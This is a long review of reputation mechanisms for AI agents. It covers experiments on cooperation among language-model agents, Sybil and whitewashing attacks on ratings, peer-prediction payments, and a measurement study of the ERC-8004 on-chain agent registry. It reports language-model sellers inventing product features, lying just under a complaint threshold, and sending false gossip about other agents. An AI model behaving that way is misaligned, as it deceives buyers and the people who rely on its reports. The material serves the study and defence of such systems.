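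Some messages were wrong, though nobody had told the agents that sent them to lie. An agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just refused, and one running on Qwen3-235B publicly condemned a donor who had given. Cooperation persisted in most models despite such errors, perhaps because each agent's record consisted of several messages from different partners.

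In a harder test, Zhu and colleagues added two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. The researchers attribute this to agents checking the gossip against their own experience. When no pair meets twice, an agent can most easily catch lies about itself. If it gave but reads that it refused, it has good reason to doubt the accuser's other messages.

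### Raw records

Before each round, Tewolde and colleagues showed each agent what its next partner had done in the last three rounds and how many points each side had earned. The agents received no opinions or reputation scores, so they had to draw their own conclusions. A fuller version also showed what the partner's earlier partners had done before meeting it, which is information that norms such as stern judging require.

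All six models played in one mixed population. They were paired at random in each round, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another. Under these rules, cooperating could score higher than defecting. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator gained 1 point. If the next three partners defected in response, the defector lost 1 point each time, for an expected total loss of 1.95 points given the chance that the game would end first.

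The study also covered a shared fund for three players, an investment game and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers choose prices from 2 to 5 and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense. For comparison, the researchers tried three arrangements that don't depend on reputation. In repeated play, agents kept the same partners. A mediator moved for any agent that delegated to it, and could be set to cooperate only if everyone delegated. A contract attached payments to moves once all players had signed. The agents themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts.

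In the table, 0 per cent is what agents earned if everyone defected and 100 per cent is what they earned if everyone cooperated:

| Game | No mechanism | Partner's record | Fuller record | Repeated play | Mediator | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% | 77% | 83% | 84% |
| Shared fund | 3% | 17% | 10% | 33% | 47% | 88% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% | 36% | 67% | 71% |
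| Investment | 9% | 67% | 43% | 89% | 81% | 78% |
| **Average** | **7%** | **32%** | **23%** | **59%** | **70%** | **80%** |

The average of 32 per cent combines very different results, since records helped a good deal in the investment game and not at all in the traveler's dilemma. In the investment game, the two players' combined payoff depends only on whether the investor invests, because a trustee who keeps everything gains exactly what the investor loses. The 67 per cent figure for that game therefore measures investors' willingness to take the risk, not trustees' honesty.

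Mediators and contracts did better on average than reputation records, but both need someone with the power to enforce them, while a record only needs someone to keep it.

The fuller record did worse than the simple one in all four games, most clearly in the shared fund and the investment game. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they laid it out, hurt more than it helped. The agents had to read nested lists of other agents' games, with the moves labelled only by codes. But when the researchers changed the length of the record or of the game in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record did better in two of four cases.

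As expected, the agents defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Oddly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. If this result holds, agents have little reason to build a good record.

However, the comparison may be misleading because partners had blank records only in the first round. By the second, many agents had already met a defector and may have become warier of everyone. Testing whether the good record itself put agents off would require newcomers who joined later. The agents' explanations are consistent with general wariness. A language model that classified them found uncertainty about other players in 58 per cent of the cases with records, and no mention of returning good behaviour.

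Agents also appeared to cooperate more when the game was likely to end sooner, which contradicts the theory. In the prisoner's dilemma with simple records, they achieved 54 per cent of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70 per cent, and 32 per cent when it was 90 per cent. The scoring may explain part of this difference. Tewolde and colleagues weighted each round by the chance that the game would reach it, so the first round counted for about 30 per cent of the result in the shorter game and 10 per cent in the longer one. If agents are most cooperative at the start, they will score higher in the shorter game even if they behave the same way in both.

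### Why the results differ

All three studies included a prisoner's dilemma, which makes a fairer comparison than the headline figures. The baselines are almost the same, but the gains are not:

| | RepuNet | CoopEval | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without reputation | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Cooperation with reputation | 93% | 41% | 65% |
| Agents can choose partners | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts make some agents prosocial | Yes | No | No |
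| Record of a partner | Written opinion and score | Recent moves and points | Messages from past partners |
| Models | GPT-4o mini | Six in one population | Eight, tested separately |
| Gain from cheating a cooperator, relative to the gain from mutual cooperation | Equal | Equal | One quarter |

RepuNet's lead may come partly from letting agents choose their partners. Its agents could isolate a defector, whereas a defector in CoopEval played as many games as anyone else. But partner choice isn't essential to cooperation, since agents in ALIGN's donation game gave 86 per cent of the time without it. Ren and colleagues never tested stored reputations with random pairing, so their data can't show how much partner choice contributed.

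Zhu and colleagues criticise RepuNet for including agents with prosocial prompts. Those prompts alone can't have produced the cooperation, because the same mix of agents hardly cooperated without the reputation system. ALIGN's results show that cooperation doesn't require such prompts either. They may still have helped it get started, as a few fixed reciprocators did among the reinforcement learners.

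The form of the record is a more promising explanation. Agents did best with records that contained a judgment and worst with lists of moves that they had to interpret. ALIGN provides some direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues kept the same models and game but replaced the written gossip with a 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the agents weren't told which number meant "good". Even when they were told, several models cooperated less than they had with written gossip. But nobody has tested lists of moves against written opinions in the same experiment. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work versions of their test that have built-in norms for judging behaviour.

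Differences between models are at least as large as differences between systems. With the same prompts and gossip, cooperation in ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma ranged from 17 to 100 per cent depending on the model. GPT-4o mini, the only model in RepuNet's main results, reached 95 per cent in the ALIGN test. CoopEval didn't include GPT-4o mini or any other model that ALIGN tested, so the choice of models could account for much of the gap in results.

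Mixing models may have reduced cooperation, since a few models that defect can make all the others more cautious. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users gradually switching to the models that earned the most, and under repeated play the gain from cooperation rose from 59 to 99 per cent. They could not run this simulation for reputation, where each agent's result depends on a changing mix of partners, so the 32 per cent gain found there may understate what a population of better-suited models would achieve.

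The effect of the instructions is harder to assess. Both CoopEval and ALIGN warned agents that others would learn what they did and might react, so the warning can't explain the gap between their results. ALIGN's prompts also included hints about how to reason through a repeated game, but cooperation in the donation game averaged 83 per cent without the hints, barely less than with them. For some models, reviewing their experience after each round mattered more. Without this step, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B always defected, while o4-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning mode still cooperated nearly all the time. Zhu and colleagues told the agents to be far-sighted in every version, so the effect of that instruction is unknown.

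The data show that agents can respond strongly to reputation even when they don't choose their partners and aren't given prosocial prompts. CoopEval and ALIGN differ in the form of the reputation record, the models, the mix of models and the payoffs, so the data can't show how much each contributes to the gap between their results. Running CoopEval's six models on its prisoner's dilemma with a short written opinion instead of the list of moves would isolate the effect of the record's form.

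Models newer than those in these studies are now in use, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which were both tested on the exam described in the previous section. If better reasoning makes models more sensitive to incentives, as it seems to have done for DeepSeek-V3.1, newer agents may more reliably cooperate when a good record benefits them and defect when it doesn't. An operator that replaces GPT-4o mini with a stronger model could then see cooperation collapse in a system that had seemed to work only because the old agents would cooperate regardless of their records.

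## How can scores be manipulated, and what prevents it?

An agent that can estimate the value of a good record can do the same for a fake one. It might escape a bad record by taking a new identity, praise itself through fake customers, smear its competitors, or exploit a good reputation to commit one large fraud. Defences exist against all of these, but they usually burden honest agents too.

### Starting again under a new name

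An agent with three good jobs and ten bad ones has a beta score of 0.27, while a newcomer starts at 0.5. If registration is free, the agent can raise its score by re-registering under a new name, which is called whitewashing. A system can prevent this by scoring newcomers so low that no agent gains by re-registering, but honest newcomers then start with the same low score.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much of this distrust is unavoidable. In their model, players meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the past moves made under each name, but any player can take a new name for free.

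When names are permanent, players can deter rule-breaking by defecting for just one round against anyone who has just broken the rules. This threat fails when new names are free, because offenders never use their old names again. The threat that everyone will stop cooperating after a single defection still works, but it is as fragile here as in the donation game.

A rule that puts newcomers at a disadvantage does work. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who sometimes defects in return. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round, so that a player stays for ten rounds on average. Established players then have to defect in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers to make cheating unprofitable. A newcomer earns about 0 in its first round instead of 1. Established players recover part of what newcomers lose, so the population as a whole earns about 5 per cent less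 than it would under full cooperation. If a fifth of the players leave each round, the loss is 11 per cent.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. To deter cheating, a new name must be worth less than an established one by at least the amount a cheat can gain, and honest newcomers bear that loss too because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick also conclude that starting newcomers on small deals wastes more than letting established players profit from them, because neither side gains much from a small deal. This counts against the spending caps that Tomašev and colleagues propose for agents with little reputation. But caps also limit the damage an incompetent newcomer can do, a benefit the model leaves out.

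An entry fee can replace the dues. If the system shares the fees out among its members, the money isn't wasted, but an agent that expects to stay only briefly won't get its fee back. The same fee also burdens some agents far more than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones. A fee of 100 is equivalent to a loss of 1 for a rich player, roughly what it gains by cheating once, but a loss of 100 for a poor player, whose whole stay is worth only about 10. Similarly, a $10 fee would hardly deter anyone planning a $1,000 fraud, but a provider that earns one cent per job would need 1,000 jobs to recover it.

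Friedman and Resnick prefer a third party that gives each participant a single permanent identifier for each market. The third party doesn't need to know which identifier belongs to whom. They compare this to signing a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The participant writes its chosen name on the letter. The third party checks who is asking and signs the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Encryption can do the same electronically. Other agents then distrust anyone without a name signed this way.

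Somebody still has to check real identities and make sure that nobody gets two certificates. This limit is awkward for software, because a company may have good reasons to run fifty agents. It would need either one shared record for all of them or fifty certificates, and allowing fifty certificates would also help cheats.

### Many identities at once

A whitewasher uses its names one after another, while an attacker with Sybil identities uses them all at once so they can recommend one another.

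Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful score can resist attacks with false identities if it treats all identities alike. Such a score depends only on who rated whom and how. Suppose Carol has the best score in a market of 1,000 agents. Bob creates 1,000 false identities, one for each real agent, and has them rate one another exactly as the real agents do. Because the ratings are the same, the false Carol gets the same score as the real one, and Bob does business under that name. The only way to avoid this while treating everyone alike is to give everyone the same score. According to Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, a ranking that treats identities alike can be manipulated even if the attacker can add only one identity.

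A score can avoid this result if its calculation starts from particular agents. EigenTrust starts from its pre-trusted peers, and Bob can copy their ratings but not their pre-trusted status. Another option is to calculate every score from the standpoint of the agent that asks for it.

One method treats trust like water in pipes. Suppose Alice gives 5 units of trust to Carol and none to anyone else, and Carol gives 2 to Bob. Bob's score for Alice is the most trust that can flow from her to him, which is 2. If Bob adds a thousand Sybils that trust him completely, his score is still 2, because no one else trusts the Sybils and so Alice's trust can reach them only through Bob. But if Alice's trust in Dave flows through Bob, Bob can cut it off and overtake Dave in her ranking. PathRank, another method, prevents both attacks. It scores each agent by the single strongest chain of recommendations,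 which weakens at every step, so an agent that Alice can reach only through Bob already ranks below him.

*Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* (Liu, Parkes and Seuken, 2016) uses random walks instead. A walk starts at Alice and repeatedly moves from the current agent to one it trusts, with a chance of stopping at each step. Bob's score is the chance that the walk reaches him before it stops. In the version where Bob's score is the same for every agent who looks him up, walks start at random identities. If Bob has a score of 0.1 there and creates as many Sybils as there are real agents, half of all walks will start at a Sybil that trusts only him, and his score can rise to as much as 0.55. In the personal version, every walk starts at Alice, so the Sybils don't change his score.

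In simulations where agents manipulated the scores, the personal version distinguished good agents from bad ones better than the shared version or PageRank did. The protection doesn't cover Sybils that earn real recommendations, but Liu and colleagues reason that earning recommendations through Sybils should take about as much work as earning them under one name.

Personal scores don't help newcomers, the agents that need them most. If Alice has just joined the market and has no history with anyone, her walks have no links to follow. Methods that resist attack can also be less accurate when nobody attacks. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research that found the flow method and a similar shortest-path method less informative than PageRank among honest agents. Even under the personal version, Bob does best by rating nobody, since any recommendation he makes can only help his competitors.

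### False praise and false complaints

Many marketplaces simply publish an average. If a provider has *n* honest ratings with an average of *m*, on a scale with a maximum of *S*, the number of top ratings that raises the average to a target *T* is

*n* (*T* − *m*) / (*S* − *T*)

A provider with 20 honest ratings averaging 80 on a 100-point scale needs 20 more top ratings to raise its average to 90, 60 to reach 95, and 380 to reach 99. The number grows in proportion to the honest ratings, so a provider with 200 of them would need 200 top ratings to go from 80 to 90.

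Lowering a provider's high average takes far fewer false ratings than raising it, because the average has much more room to fall. If the lowest rating is 0, the number of false complaints needed to bring the average down to *T* is *n* (*m* − *T*) / *T*, so three are enough to bring the average of the same 20 ratings from 80 to below 70.

The median, or middle rating, is harder to move when honest raters largely agree. Suppose ten honest clients give a provider 78 and ten give it 82:

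| False ratings added | Mean, if they are all 100 | Median | Mean, if they are all 0 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 82.6 | 82 | 69.6 | 78 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 82 | 53.3 | 78 |
| 19 | 89.7 | 82 | 41.0 | 78 |
| 21 | 90.2 | **100** | 39.0 | **0** |

The median barely moves until false ratings outnumber honest ones, and then the attacker controls it completely. False ratings can raise the median to a target once they, plus the honest ratings at or above the target, outnumber the honest ratings below it.

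When ratings are split, the median can be easier to manipulate than the mean. If ten clients give 60 and ten give 100, one extra rating of 100 moves the median from 80 to 100 but the mean only to 81. The median also hides failures. A provider that does 51 perfect jobs and 49 worthless ones has a median of 100, so the mean or the beta score is a better choice for work that either succeeds or fails.

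All of these figures depend on the scale having limits. If raters can enter a number of any size, a single rater can move the mean to any value. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that a single input could move the aggregate score in an open registry for AI agents.

A platform can also filter out suspicious ratings before it calculates scores. The usual filter removes ratings that are far from the majority's. It fails when most ratings are false, and it can discard honest clients' ratings even when most are true. For example, if Bob uses the "playbook" attack and cheats only a few clients, the filter would discard their complaints.

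Counting only one rating per client, as eBay does, stops two agents from repeatedly raising each other's scores, but a seller can still rate itself under fifty names. Accepting ratings only from paying customers means that each fake rating requires a purchase. If purchases cost a cent each, though, 20 top ratings cost only 20 cents, and the seller gets most of that back.

Gaur and colleagues would gradually replace other agents' reports with the client's own experience. In their example, the weight given to the client's experience rises by one percentage point with each deal, so other agents' reports, including any false ones, would still make up three-quarters of the score after 25 deals. A faster rise would protect the client from false reports sooner, but the score would then rely on very little evidence.

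Some operators keep their formulas secret so that attackers can't plan around them, but this also prevents honest agents from checking their scores. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) describes the field as a patchwork of improvised techniques, like cryptography before it had a theory. He proposes a system and proves that it works even under very pessimistic assumptions.

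### Saving up for one large fraud

A seller can exploit its score without false ratings by earning good ratings on small jobs and then cheating on a large one. Weighting ratings by the value of the deal makes this harder, but it doesn't deter a seller that plans to disappear afterwards, so the market has to limit what such a seller can take.

In a scheme called Trunits, which Gaur and colleagues review, a seller must own enough units of trust to cover each sale. The market operator holds these units until the buyer has judged the result. If the buyer is satisfied, the seller gets the units back with some extra. If not, the seller loses them. Suppose a seller starts with 10 units, needs one unit per dollar, and earns a tenth of a unit for every dollar of successful sales. It has to complete $9,900 of honest business before it can make a $1,000 sale.

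This also helps with what Gaur and colleagues call reputation lag, the time between a fraud and the fall in the seller's score. A program that makes 100 sales an hour can cheat 2,400 buyers if complaints take a day to appear. With Trunits, unfinished sales tie up the seller's units, so the total at risk can't exceed what the seller has earned. But a competent newcomer can't take a large job, even if a client urgently needs it done, and the operator has to decide who is right when the buyer and seller disagree.

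### Silence, retaliation and inflated ratings

Even real clients may not report what they saw. Writing a report takes effort and mainly benefits others. Friedman and Resnick also note that eBay's founder urged users to leave negative ratings when a seller deserved them, apparently because many feared retaliation. Other sellers paid buyers not to complain. One buyer told the researchers that after a mix-up the seller sent him a cheque for more than the item's price and asked him not to leave a negative comment.

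Suppose 60 per cent of satisfied clients leave a rating but only 20 per cent of dissatisfied ones do. A provider that fails at one job in ten will have 96 per cent positive ratings, and one that fails at three in ten will have 88 per cent. The ratings rank the two providers correctly, but if Alice needs a provider that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, she will hire the first, which succeeds only 90 per cent of the time.

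A marketplace can reduce retaliation by publishing both sides' ratings at the same moment, although this delays warnings to other clients. An operator can also program its agents to report after every job, which takes them very little work. But a program that maximises its operator's profit has the same incentives as a person to misreport, either for a bribe or to avoid a bad rating in return.

### Paying for truthful reports

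Paying a fixed amount per rating would bring in more ratings, but not necessarily better ones. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed a method called peer prediction, in which the platform pays each rater according to how well its report predicts what another rater says. This rewards honest ratings even if the platform never learns the truth.

Miller and colleagues give an example with two kinds of product, adapted here to services. Suppose half of all services are good and satisfy 85 per cent of their clients, while the other half are poor and satisfy 45 per cent. Carol and Dave have both used the same service, and Carol is dissatisfied. She now thinks the service is more likely to be a poor one, which lowers her estimate of the chance that Dave is satisfied from 65 to 54 per cent. If the platform simply paid raters for agreeing, she would do better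 to lie and say she was satisfied.

Instead, the platform uses her report to update its own forecast. If Carol reports satisfaction, it puts the chance that Dave will do the same at 71 per cent. If she reports dissatisfaction, it puts the chance at 54 per cent. It then pays her according to *p*, the probability that this forecast gave to what Dave actually reports:

payment = 125 + 100 ln *p*

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the 125 keeps all payments above zero. The possible payments, in points, are:

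| Carol reports | Dave reports satisfaction | Dave reports dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 91 | 1 |
| Dissatisfaction | 63 | 48 |

As long as Dave is honest, Carol can expect 56 points for telling the truth and 49 for lying if she is dissatisfied, or 65 and 58 if she is satisfied. She doesn't have to calculate this herself, provided she trusts the platform to do it properly.

The weakness is that honesty is Carol's best strategy only if Dave is honest too. If every rater always reports satisfaction, each gets 91 points, compared with an average of 62 when everyone is honest. No rater can gain by changing alone, so this is an equilibrium too. Always reporting dissatisfaction is another, though each rater then gets only 48 points.

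Loiseau considers these outcomes less likely than honesty. But *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* notes that with two possible ratings, every payment scheme of this kind has a lying equilibrium that pays more than the truthful one. Software agents might well find it, because many of them run on the same few models and could all arrive at the best-paid answer without communicating. The paper also designs payments that can resist collusion in some cases, such as when colluders all follow the same strategy and can't share their earnings.

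Overcoming a bribe can also be expensive. If Carol is dissatisfied, she gains only 7 points by telling the truth. If a seller offers her a dollar to lie, each point has to be worth more than 14 cents to outweigh the bribe, and the platform then pays about $9 for an average honest report. Miller and colleagues suggest having raters fund one another's payments, which saves the platform money but leaves the average rater with no net reward for taking part.

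Peer prediction also assumes that the platform has enough past data to know how often good and poor services satisfy their clients, and that each service treats all its clients alike. Miller and colleagues warn that if sellers deliberately vary their quality, one client's experience may no longer help predict another's. For example, if Bob cheats Carol but treats Dave well, Carol's honest complaint is no help in predicting Dave's report.

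### Penalties based on complaints alone

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty that relies only on complaints, in a simulated market where language models wrote product listings. The products came from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each model saw some of a product's true features, along with competing listings. It could add other features, which counted as fabricated if they weren't in the product's full catalogue record.

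Telling the models to be honest did little. With a standard instruction to be truthful, 63 to 80 per cent of the features they added under competitive pressure were false. Of the six wordings tested, only a warning that lying would damage the seller's reputation helped much, and it worked only on GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the warning, their rates fell to 48 and 43 per cent, even when the prompt urged them to win at all costs. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed above 70 per cent. When language-model buyers were given an honest listing and one with a single invented feature, they chose the dishonest listing at least 80 per cent of the time.

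The platform in the simulation can't check any product. It sees only how many buyers complain, and about 5 per cent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake. In each round, the system, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation by

*c* (1 + 3.6*r*) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where *r* is the seller's current reputation, from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. Below a complaint rate of 7.5 per cent there is no penalty, so ordinary mistakes don't hurt honest sellers. Above it, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much per complaint as one with a reputation of 0. The reasoning is that buyers check trusted sellers less carefully, so each complaint about them probably stands for more undetected lies. Yang and colleagues assumed how strong this effect is and did not measure it.

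They compared CARP with other rules in markets of 30 sellers over five rounds. The table shows how much of its normal sales an honest seller kept:

| Rule | Honest seller's sales |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 100% |
| Constant penalty per complaint | 91% |
| Beta score | 96% |
| Score that favours recent complaints | 96% |
| Alarm after complaints accumulate | 96% |
| CARP without the 7.5% allowance | 89% |
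| CARP | 100% |

CARP also had the best overall result with all four models, counting both misled buyers and the sales that honest sellers lost.

The penalty protected buyers mainly by reducing dishonest sellers' sales. On its own, it hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers added a short note to a seller's prompt after any round in which its reputation had fallen. The note told the model to watch its reputation and sales and to reconsider whatever might have hurt them, without mentioning honesty. When the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points in the other two. When the note was removed after each round, the models went back to lying as soon as their reputations recovered.

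A neutral note of the same length, at the same moments, had no effect. Explaining the link between lying, reputation and sales in every round led the models to write about correcting themselves, but around half of the features they added were still false. Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, which seems fair, since the models kept lying when they faced no penalty for it. But a platform can't normally edit the prompts of other companies' agents. It would need their operators to add the note, and the operators have a reason to do so only if the lies lose them more in sales than they bring in.

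Sellers can also try to lie just enough to stay within the allowance. A seller that judged this perfectly would mislead only 2.3 per cent of buyers. This would rise to 8.8 per cent if misled buyers complained 30 per cent of the time, and the system would stop working if they complained barely more often than satisfied buyers. When told to use this strategy, the models lied far too much, lost their reputations and still misled 24 to 35 per cent of buyers. A more capable model might calculate better and so mislead fewer buyers.

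The simulated complaints came only from buyers who were misled or made honest mistakes, and Yang and colleagues leave colluding sellers to later work. An honest seller with 100 buyers and five mistaken complaints is within the allowance. A competitor that buys from the seller three times and complains each time pushes the seller over the allowance. Each further false complaint then counts in full, and the sellers with the best reputations lose the most from each one.

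## What happened when AI agents got an open reputation registry?

Most of the defences described so far need an operator that collects the ratings, filters them or holds a deposit. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording the reputations of AI agents without such an operator. It went live on 29 January 2026 on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a ledger that many independent computers maintain together so that nobody can quietly change or delete an entry. Anyone can open an account, called a wallet, without proving who they are. Each wallet has a public address and a secret key, and its holder pays a small fee for every entry.

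### Three registries and no official score

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed three registries, each run by a smart contract, a program stored on the blockchain. In the version now in use, the identity registry gives every agent a numbered token that its owner can transfer or sell. The token links to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of pieces of work, for instance by a validator that redoes the job and loses a deposit if it reports dishonestly. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), the developers withdrew the validation registry for rework, so the official deployment has only the first two.

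Any wallet can rate any agent, except the wallets of the agent's owner and operators. A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's address, a value, up to two tags for what the value measures, and sometimes a link to a file with details. Anyone can attach a reply to a rating. Reviewers can withdraw their ratings, but these stay visible as withdrawn.

QuickNode displays one such record from 7 June 2026. It gives an agent that offers to detect Sybil identities a value of 84 and the tags "accuracy" and "sybil-detector". The reviewer describes the task as checking the agent's declared role and registration and confirming that it responded, but mentions no test of its detection accuracy.

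An earlier text of the standard, on Ethereum's website, limited ratings to between 0 and 100 and required each client to have the agent's signed permission. The deployed contracts have neither restriction. An agent therefore can't silence an unhappy client by withholding permission, but strangers can give it practically any rating.

The designers deliberately left scoring to the registry's users. Singh reports that people who discussed the proposal thought a single official number would encourage gaming and monopoly. Clients also need different things, such as fast responses or high trading returns. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* suggests that clients choose their own sources, such as a monitoring service they trust to check whether agents respond. Davide Crapis, one of the designers, also proposed independent monitoring services in February 2026, according to RNWY. The smart contract can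 return an average, but the client has to name the reviewers to include.

The designers acknowledge in the text on Ethereum's website that Sybil identities can inflate the reputations of fake agents. They see their contribution as making feedback public in a common format, and expect others to build reputation systems on top of it. By their account, then, they never intended an unfiltered average to serve as a score.

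### The record up to May 2026

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
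| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Records without evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once those records are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

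Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents had no link to a description file, and the top 1 per cent of wallets owned more than half of all agents. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but the files were often copies. Some 49,000 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, were described by the same sentence about an AI trading agent. Even when an agent declares a service, that service may not work.

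Some platforms register agents for their users, so bulk registration isn't necessarily a sign of fraud. An account associated with one of these platforms, Nookplot, received 6,975 agents on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set out four conditions that an agent's average rating must meet before clients can rely on it: commensurability, robustness, groundedness and economic soundness. They found that the registry met none of them.

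Commensurability means all the ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale. Among 19 Ethereum ratings tagged "review", the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers used a five-point scale and others a hundred-point one. A client that averaged a 5 out of 5 with an 86 out of 100 would get 45.5. On Base, 730 records held an agent's revenue instead of a rating.

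A score is robust if a few false ratings can't move it far. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, yet one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to 0. Even if the contract limited ratings to between 0 and 100, a single top rating would be enough to lift the typical agent's average to 90.

Grounded feedback reflects a real interaction that others can verify, but hardly any records included a proof of payment or a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without attaching a receipt, so Xiong and colleagues also searched the payment history on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever paid anyone using the type of payment that x402 uses, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the feedback. Some of the others may have used free services or paid in another way, but nothing on the blockchain supports their ratings.

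A reputation system is economically sound only if manipulating a score costs more than it brings in. The median fee for one rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received $0.70 in total, 259 times the fee. Nobody has measured how much a false rating adds to an agent's revenue, but at these fees even a small increase would exceed the cost.

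### How the researchers flagged reviewers

A new wallet needs money for fees before it can do anything, and the blockchain shows who sent the first payment. Xiong and colleagues traced these payments and grouped reviewers whose money originally came from the same wallet, on one chain or across several.

The largest groups look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, almost three-quarters of all feedback on the chain. In 73 per cent of those records, the rating was exactly 70. On Base, 80 wallets each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets then did nothing more. The operator had funded them through a smart contract. The flagging method doesn't count contracts as funders, so it can miss such groups.

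It can also flag unrelated people. Cryptocurrency exchanges commonly pay withdrawals from a shared wallet, so two customers of the same exchange can have the same first funder. Excluding smart contracts doesn't prevent this, because such a wallet is often an ordinary account. *AgentValve*, discussed below, uses the more cautious term "candidate coordinated campaigns", as do Xiong and colleagues when describing their method.

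The flags are hard to interpret, as the records with payment proofs show. Of 770 such records on Base, 92.6 per cent came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among records without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that an attached proof means little, because the registry never checks it. But 669 records included a traceable payment code, and 668 of those codes led to actual payments into one marketplace's escrow account. The reviewers may have been sellers buying from themselves, or real customers whose wallets got their first funds from the same platform.

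Coordinated feedback is not always false praise. Among agents that still had other feedback after the researchers removed the flagged records, removal lowered scores on Ethereum by a median of 11 points, as one would expect if flagged reviewers had inflated them. On BNB Smart Chain it raised scores by 9 points, and on Base it made almost no difference. A monitoring service that rated thousands of agents from several wallets would also be flagged, even if all its ratings were accurate.

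The removal figures therefore show how much of the feedback depends on linked wallets, and the fraudulent share could be much lower. The mixed scales, missing evidence and low fees are reasons not to use the raw averages regardless of the flags, because they are directly visible in the records.

### Other counts

*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) found the same pattern among the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 listed a service and 628 had feedback. A single client wrote 66 per cent of the feedback, or about 645 of the 980 records for these agents in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026).

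OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* reports that Ethereum had about 34,000 agents by 9 June, and that 95 per cent of them had never received a rating. Agents rarely rated one another. OB-David suspects that Ethereum's fees discourage feedback and that most dealings between agents go unrecorded on the blockchain, so having few ratings there doesn't prove that agents seldom work together.

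The most recent detailed count is from 3 August. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 agents and 527,270 feedback records on 26 chains. Their figures for individual chains don't fit well with the earlier ones:

| | Agents, May | Agents, August | Feedback, May | Feedback, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 29,172 | 3,058 | 3,209 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 238,206 | 29,444 | 11,705 |
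| Base | 50,985 | 40,591 | 122,798 | 418,959 |

Since nobody can delete entries from a blockchain, the drops in the counts probably come from different counting methods. Xiong and colleagues read the individual entries, while Jin and colleagues used totals from a public interface. The registry has kept growing, but these two studies can't show by how much.

### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues propose six changes, which they have not built or tested:

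| Problem | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Placeholders look like working agents | A standard test of whether an agent is live, with inactive ones hidden from searches |
| Mixed scales | An official list of tags, each with a unit and a permitted range |
| One rating can move an average | A median or trimmed mean, with a limit on each reviewer's influence |
| No evidence of an interaction | A verifiable payment or task for each rating, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without one |
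| Ratings cost almost nothing | A deposit that a reviewer can lose in a dispute, or more weight for reviewers who have paid more |
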